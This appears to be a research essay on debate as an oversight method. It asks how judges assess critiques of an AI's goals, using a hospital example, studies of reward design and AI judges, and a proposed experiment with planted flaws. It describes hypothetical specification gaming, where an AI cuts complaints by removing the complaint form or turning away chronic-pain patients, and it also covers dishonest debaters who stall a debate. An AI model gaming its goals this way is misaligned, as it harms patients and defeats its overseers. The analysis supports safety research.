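Abstaining can also decide who wins. If a plan goes ahead unless a judge rejects it, a dishonest defender only has to make the debate impossible to settle. A dishonest objector can block a plan the same way if it needs the judge's approval. The supervisor could instead count an unsettled debate against whichever side introduced the long argument. Debaters would then have a reason to look for shorter or sturdier arguments, but a debater whose true answer has no such argument would lose.

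## What do the results predict for people judging critiques of an AI's stated goals?

Suppose an AI system that helps run a hospital honestly reports that one of its goals is to "reduce the number of complaints patients file". A second AI, the critic, objects that the system could meet this goal by making complaints harder to file. A third, the defender, replies that the system wouldn't do that. A person has to judge whether the goal is dangerous.

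The experiments suggest that the judge will usually understand a loophole in a goal once the critic describes it, but will have much more trouble predicting whether the AI would use it. If most goals are safe, most of the goals that the judge calls dangerous may be safe too. These predictions are based on experiments with other tasks, because nobody seems to have tested people on critiques of an AI's goals.

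### Four questions behind one verdict

The critic and the defender may both be right, because a plan can satisfy a goal without being the plan the system would choose. A judge who misses this may pick the side that sounds better. Answering four separate questions makes the disagreement clearer.

| Question for the judge | In the hospital | Most similar task | How well the results carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
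| What does the goal mean? | It covers complaints that patients file, not unhappiness | A question that a quotation can settle | Well, but the judge can already read the goal |
| What would satisfy it? | Better care, or no complaint form | Code that a reviewer can test | Fairly well for finding loopholes, less well for the final verdict |
| What would the system probably do? | Improve care, or remove the form | A long chain of inference | Poorly, and the evidence there is discouraging |
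| Would that be bad? | Some injured patients might go unheard | A contested belief | Weakly, because the experiments used questions of fact |

### What the goal means and what would satisfy it

Verified quotations helped judges of the story debates. A debate about an AI's stated goal has less to add because the judge can already see the whole goal, but it could still expose an ambiguity, such as whether a complaint from a patient's daughter counts.

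The critic needs only one example to show that a harmful plan would satisfy the goal, just as one failed test shows that a program has a bug. Suppose the hospital receives 400 complaints a year. It then makes patients post a letter instead of filling in an online form, and complaints fall to 150. The system has met its goal, and the judge can see this without trusting the critic.

People often fail to think of such examples themselves. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check sets of rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag on a grid. For each set, people had to say whether it was valid, meaning that every plan that obeyed it would win, whether some plans that obeyed it would lose, or whether no plan could obey it. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the sets were valid, so calling them all valid would have scored about 50%.

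People were especially bad at noticing rules that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people found one winning plan and stopped looking. A judge could make the same mistake with the hospital by imagining better care, seeing that complaints would fall, and approving the goal. A critic who mentions the complaint form gives the judge the example they didn't look for.

The experiment had no critic, so it can't show how much one would help. People did no better when they read the rules in English, so the notation wasn't the only difficulty. The thirteen participants who said they were familiar with this kind of logic were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

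Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, studied people who work with reward functions, the formulas that score an AI agent's behavior during training. One of their examples gives a self-driving car 10 points for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 points

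so the formula prefers that car to a parked one. Most people would rather leave the car parked, but they may not notice the problem until they do the sum.

In the experiment, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for a simulated creature that needed food and water. They chose correctly 65% of the time on their own and 93% of the time when they also saw an alignment score for each function. The score compares the function's ranking of possible outcomes with an expert's ranking. When there are no ties,

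score = (pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) ÷ all pairs

Suppose people prefer better care (300 complaints) to no change (400), and no change to removing the form (150). The hospital system's goal ranks removing the form first, better care second and no change last. The two rankings match on one of the three pairs and differ on two, so the goal's score is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33, on a scale from −1 to 1.

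The practitioners improved far more than people usually do with critiques, but the score nearly gave them the answer. Someone also has to list and rank the outcomes before the score can be computed. If that list left out the missing form, the hospital goal would get a perfect score. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a later study of whether the score helps people write reward functions for a game about landing a spacecraft.

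People sometimes reach the wrong verdict even after reading a true critique. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people accept or reject a robot's plans for moving balls between rooms. People were right 76% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading an explanation that stated whether the plan was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The explanations were always true, so people were still wrong 12% of the time after being told the right answer. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have rejected a false explanation.

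A critique of the hospital goal should therefore help the judge see what would satisfy the goal, because the judge can check the critic's example. The critique may help less with the overall verdict, as in the summary and code experiments.

### Predicting what the system would do

The defender accepts that removing the form would reduce complaints but denies that the system would remove it. To decide who is right, the judge has to estimate whether the system would think of removing the form, whether it could, whether it would prefer that to improving care, and whether the staff would stop it.

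Small disagreements about each step add up. These figures are invented.

| Step | Defender's estimate | Critic's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The system thinks of removing the form | 80% | 90% |
| It has enough control over the form | 70% | 80% |
| It prefers this to improving care | 50% | 60% |
| Nobody stops it | 50% | 60% |
| All four happen | 14% | 26% |

Each percentage assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The two sides differ by only ten points on each step, but the critic thinks the harmful outcome is almost twice as likely. The judge can't use quotations from the goal to decide whether 50% or 60% is right. The physics debaters had similar trouble with obfuscated arguments.

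People may also misunderstand the system itself. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) traces badly chosen reward functions partly to people's false beliefs about an AI agent and their limited ability to predict how it will act. The judge could approve a bad goal for the same reasons.

A believable plan can add to the problem. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with AI agents on everyday tasks such as booking flights and paying by credit card. Taking part in the planning and execution helped people fix errors, but it didn't help them judge when to trust the result. The researchers think that plausible but wrong plans may have misled them. The defender's account of how the system would improve patient care could mislead people in the same way.

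The technology debates are therefore probably a better guide to this question than the story debates. Judges of the technology debates were right 58% of the time. Testing the system in a simulated hospital would give the judge something to check, but the system might behave differently in a real hospital.

The judge can sometimes avoid making the prediction. If adding "without making complaints harder to file" to the goal has little downside, the hospital should probably add it whether the chance of harm is 14% or 26%. The new goal may have other loopholes, so it needs a critique too.

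### Deciding whether the outcome is bad

Nearly everyone would object to a hospital that silences injured patients. But the critic's example might instead be a rule that patients must talk to a nurse before they file a complaint. The nurse might solve many problems immediately, but the requirement might also discourage patients who are afraid of the staff from complaining.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argue that questions of value are mixed with questions of fact. Arguments may help the judge estimate how many frightened patients would give up, which is a question of fact. But it is a question of value how many quick solutions would make up for one serious complaint that nobody hears about. The experiments on COVID-19 and unfamiliar technology scored only factual answers, so they can't show whether debate improves answers to questions of value.

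Irving and Askell suggest defining the right answer to a question of value as the one a person would give with unlimited knowledge and time to think, and without their biases. An experimenter can't look up that answer, and Irving and Askell add that real people may not have a consistent one.

Irving and Askell also warn that debate may amplify the judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who will give up a prejudice when a debater points it out could become fairer. But a judge who thinks patients who complain are mostly troublemakers may reward the defender for agreeing. Debate may help when judges are above some level of ability and do harm when they are below it, though Irving and Askell say this is only an intuition.

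Experimenters can test parts of a judgment even when they don't know the whole answer. Irving and Askell cite a study in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 résumés with either white-sounding or African American-sounding names. Nobody knew which applicants deserved a reply, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. An experimenter could similarly change which group of patients the new complaint rule affects and see whether judges change their verdicts.

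If people still disagree about the outcome, Irving and Askell recommend delay or an action acceptable on every view. Delay does the hospital little harm if the system hasn't started work, but more if the system is already preventing the mistakes that patients complain about.

### How many "dangerous" verdicts would be right?

Suppose people judge 1,000 goals, 100 of which are dangerous. Their judgments could be right 70% of the time, as after the COVID-19 debates, or 88% of the time, as after the story debates.

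| | 70% accuracy | 88% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous goals rejected | 70 | 88 |
| Safe goals rejected | 270 | 108 |
| Dangerous goals approved | 30 | 12 |
| Safe goals approved | 630 | 792 |
| Share of "dangerous" verdicts that are right | 21% | 45% |
| Share of approved goals that are dangerous | 4.5% | 1.5% |

If d is the share of goals that are dangerous and a is the judges' accuracy, then

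share of "dangerous" verdicts that are right = d × a ÷ [d × a + (1 − d) × (1 − a)]

share of approved goals that are dangerous = d × (1 − a) ÷ [d × (1 − a) + (1 − d) × a]

Even at 88% accuracy, most "dangerous" verdicts are wrong, because there are nine times as many safe goals as dangerous ones. The approvals are more useful. Without review, 10% of the goals that go ahead would be dangerous, compared with 4.5% when judges are 70% accurate and 1.5% when they are 88% accurate. But at 70% accuracy, judges would block 270 safe goals out of every 1,000 goals reviewed in order to stop 70 dangerous ones.

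The 10% figure is an assumption, and nobody knows the real share. If judges were 70% accurate and half of all goals were dangerous, as in an experiment with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 70% of their "dangerous" verdicts would be right. If 1% of goals were dangerous, about 2% of those verdicts would be right. The calculation also assumes that accuracy on other tasks carries over to judging goals, and that judges don't change how they decide when dangerous goals are rare.

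The least believable assumption is that judges are equally accurate on safe and dangerous goals. Siu and colleagues' participants leaned toward approving rules, valid or not. An alarming critique could instead make judges lean toward rejecting goals. The judges in this table all average 70% accuracy across the two kinds of goal.

| Dangerous goals rejected | Safe goals approved | "Dangerous" verdicts that are right | Approved goals that are dangerous |
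|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 85% | 29% | 5.6% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% | 4.5% |
| 85% | 55% | 17% | 2.9% |

A supervisor who knows only the average can't tell these judges apart. Yet the share of approved goals that are dangerous is almost twice as high for the approving judge as for the suspicious one.

At these rates, a "dangerous" verdict is a good reason to review a goal again, but not to abandon it. If a second judge with 70% accuracy reviewed the 340 rejected goals, 38% of the goals that both judges rejected would be dangerous. The second judge would also approve 21 of the 70 dangerous goals that the first had caught. These figures assume that the judges make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they read the same misleading critique.

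### A critic who knows better and a judge who checks

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied a similar arrangement with language models as judges in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. One model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

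The critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested, including Claude Opus 4.6 with the older Opus 4.5 as judge. In those three, the judge's accuracy was 8 to 11 points higher than with open consultancy, mostly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no reliable difference in the other two pairs.

Elasky and colleagues found that two conditions separated the successes from the failures. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of relying on the critic's word. In the successful pairs, the judge did its own checking in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts it gave after a debate. In one unsuccessful pair, the figure fell from 82% with a single adviser to 31% when a critic was added. The judge often summarized the critic's objection without testing it.

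In the hospital case, the critic must be able to find loopholes that the judge would miss. The judge must then work out that removing the form would reduce complaints, not just note that an expert AI has objected. A supervisor could require the judge to write down the harmful plan and how it would affect the number of complaints before giving a verdict.

Both conditions are harder to meet when the judge has to decide what the system would do. The critic may be no better than the judge at predicting this, and a judge who can check little may defer to the critic.

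The evidence for the two conditions is limited. The researchers tested only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the results can't show which condition matters more. The tasks also had answers that software can check, and the researchers don't claim that the pattern extends to tasks with less definite answers.

An updated post by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), raises a problem for the second condition. For the pair that did well on code, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Critics make more mistakes on harder questions, which may explain part of the drop. But the researchers also say the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, so a judge that writes out a check can apparently still repeat the critic's mistake.

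If so, the arrangement is only about as reliable as the critic. That may be good enough when the critic is honest and capable, but it gives little protection against a critic that is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues' critics were free to agree with the answer and had no training in winning debates. One commenter objected that this was an elaborate way of grading answers, not an adversarial debate.

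The experiments also showed no benefit from letting the model and the critic reply to each other, so a single critique may be enough for the judge to see what would satisfy the goal. The defender's reply in the hospital case is still useful because it is about what the system would do rather than what would satisfy the goal.

The updated post also includes mathematics problems. On these, a critic helped one of the pairs that had failed on code, making its judge five points more accurate than open consultancy did. But on a score that gives right and wrong answers equal weight, the judge scored 0.75 both with the critic and when it saw only the answer, with no arguments. The critic may therefore have helped mainly by counteracting the adviser's persuasive defense of its own answer.

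### A critic with the same blind spot

In all these experiments, the judge and critic came from the same family of models. Another commenter pointed out that related models may overlook the same errors, and the researchers thought this was likely enough to plan tests with unrelated models.

Suppose the hospital system and its critic both assume that the hospital will treat the same patients next year. Neither notices that the system could reduce complaints by sending away people with chronic pain, who complain more than most patients. The critic objects only to removing the complaint form. The hospital rewrites the goal to protect the form, and the judge approves the new version.

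Honesty doesn't solve this problem, because the system can't disclose a plan it hasn't formed yet. A debate between the two AIs wouldn't help either, since neither has detected the flaw.

The table shows how such a blind spot could affect a review of 1,000 goals, 100 of them dangerous. It assumes that critics never raise false objections, that the judge accepts every objection, and that critics miss flaws independently except where they share a blind spot.

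| Critics | Dangerous goals found | Dangerous share of the remaining goals |
|---|---|---|
| One critic that finds 80% of flaws | 80 | 2.2% |
| One critic that is blind to half the flaws and finds 80% of the others | 40 | 6.3% |
| Two copies of the critic with the blind spot | 48 | 5.5% |
| The critic with the blind spot and an unrelated one that finds 80% of all flaws | 88 | 1.3% |

A second copy of the same critic adds little, while an unrelated critic more than doubles the number of dangerous goals found. In practice, models from different companies may miss some of the same problems because they learned from similar text. A nurse or a patients' representative might notice problems that all of the models miss.

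### An experiment with planted flaws

There seems to be no published experiment in which people judged both true and false critiques of an AI's goals. Closer matches may exist in research on reviews of software requirements, or on AI constitutions, the written principles that some companies use to train their models. A direct experiment could work like this:

1. Researchers build simulated organizations, including a hospital, with a fixed list of actions that an AI manager can take.
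2. They write goals in pairs, one with a planted flaw and one without it. For example, they pair the original complaints goal with a version that also requires the hospital to keep every existing way to complain. A program searches the possible plans for harmful ways to satisfy each goal.
3. They train several AI agents on each goal and record what the agents do. This shows whether agents actually use the loopholes. Muslimani and colleagues similarly trained agents with three learning methods to find out which reward functions worked better.
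4. A separate panel rates the outcomes without seeing the goals. The researchers keep only the outcomes that nearly everyone rates the same way.
5. AI critics write the most convincing objection they can to every goal, flawed or not. Some critics come from the same model family as the AI that defends the goals, and some don't.
6. Different groups of judges see the goal alone, the goal with a critique, or the goal with a critique and a defense. Another group sees the critic's example plan without any argument, and a final group can run that plan in the simulation.
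7. Judges answer the four questions separately and state their confidence, both before and after they see the extra material.

The researchers should report accuracy separately for flawed and sound goals. The group that sees only the example plan would show whether the critic's argument adds anything to its evidence, which the story debates left unclear for human judges. The group that can run the plan would show whether people check a critique when checking is easy.

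The researchers would need about 290 independent verdicts on flawed goals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share of flawed goals that judges reject. If only one goal in ten had a flaw, each group would need about 2,900 verdicts in total. The researchers could make half the goals flawed in the main experiment and use a smaller one to test whether judges behave differently when flaws are rare.

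Irving and Askell list several features of a good debate experiment that would also matter here. False answers must be plausible, and the debaters must know more than the judge, so perhaps only the AIs should see the full list of actions. The complete argument should also be too long for one side to present alone. The critic can explain the flaw in the complaint-form example in a sentence, so the experiment would also need flaws that take several steps to uncover.

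Judges should probably be able to ask questions. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate in which the judge misunderstood the question and picked the dishonest debater, while the honest one never learned what had gone wrong. Irving and Askell let the judge in their next debate ask questions throughout, and that judge picked the honest debater.

The experiment would still make one part of the problem too easy, because a program can search every plan in the simulated hospital, while a real system might reduce complaints in a way nobody thought to list.
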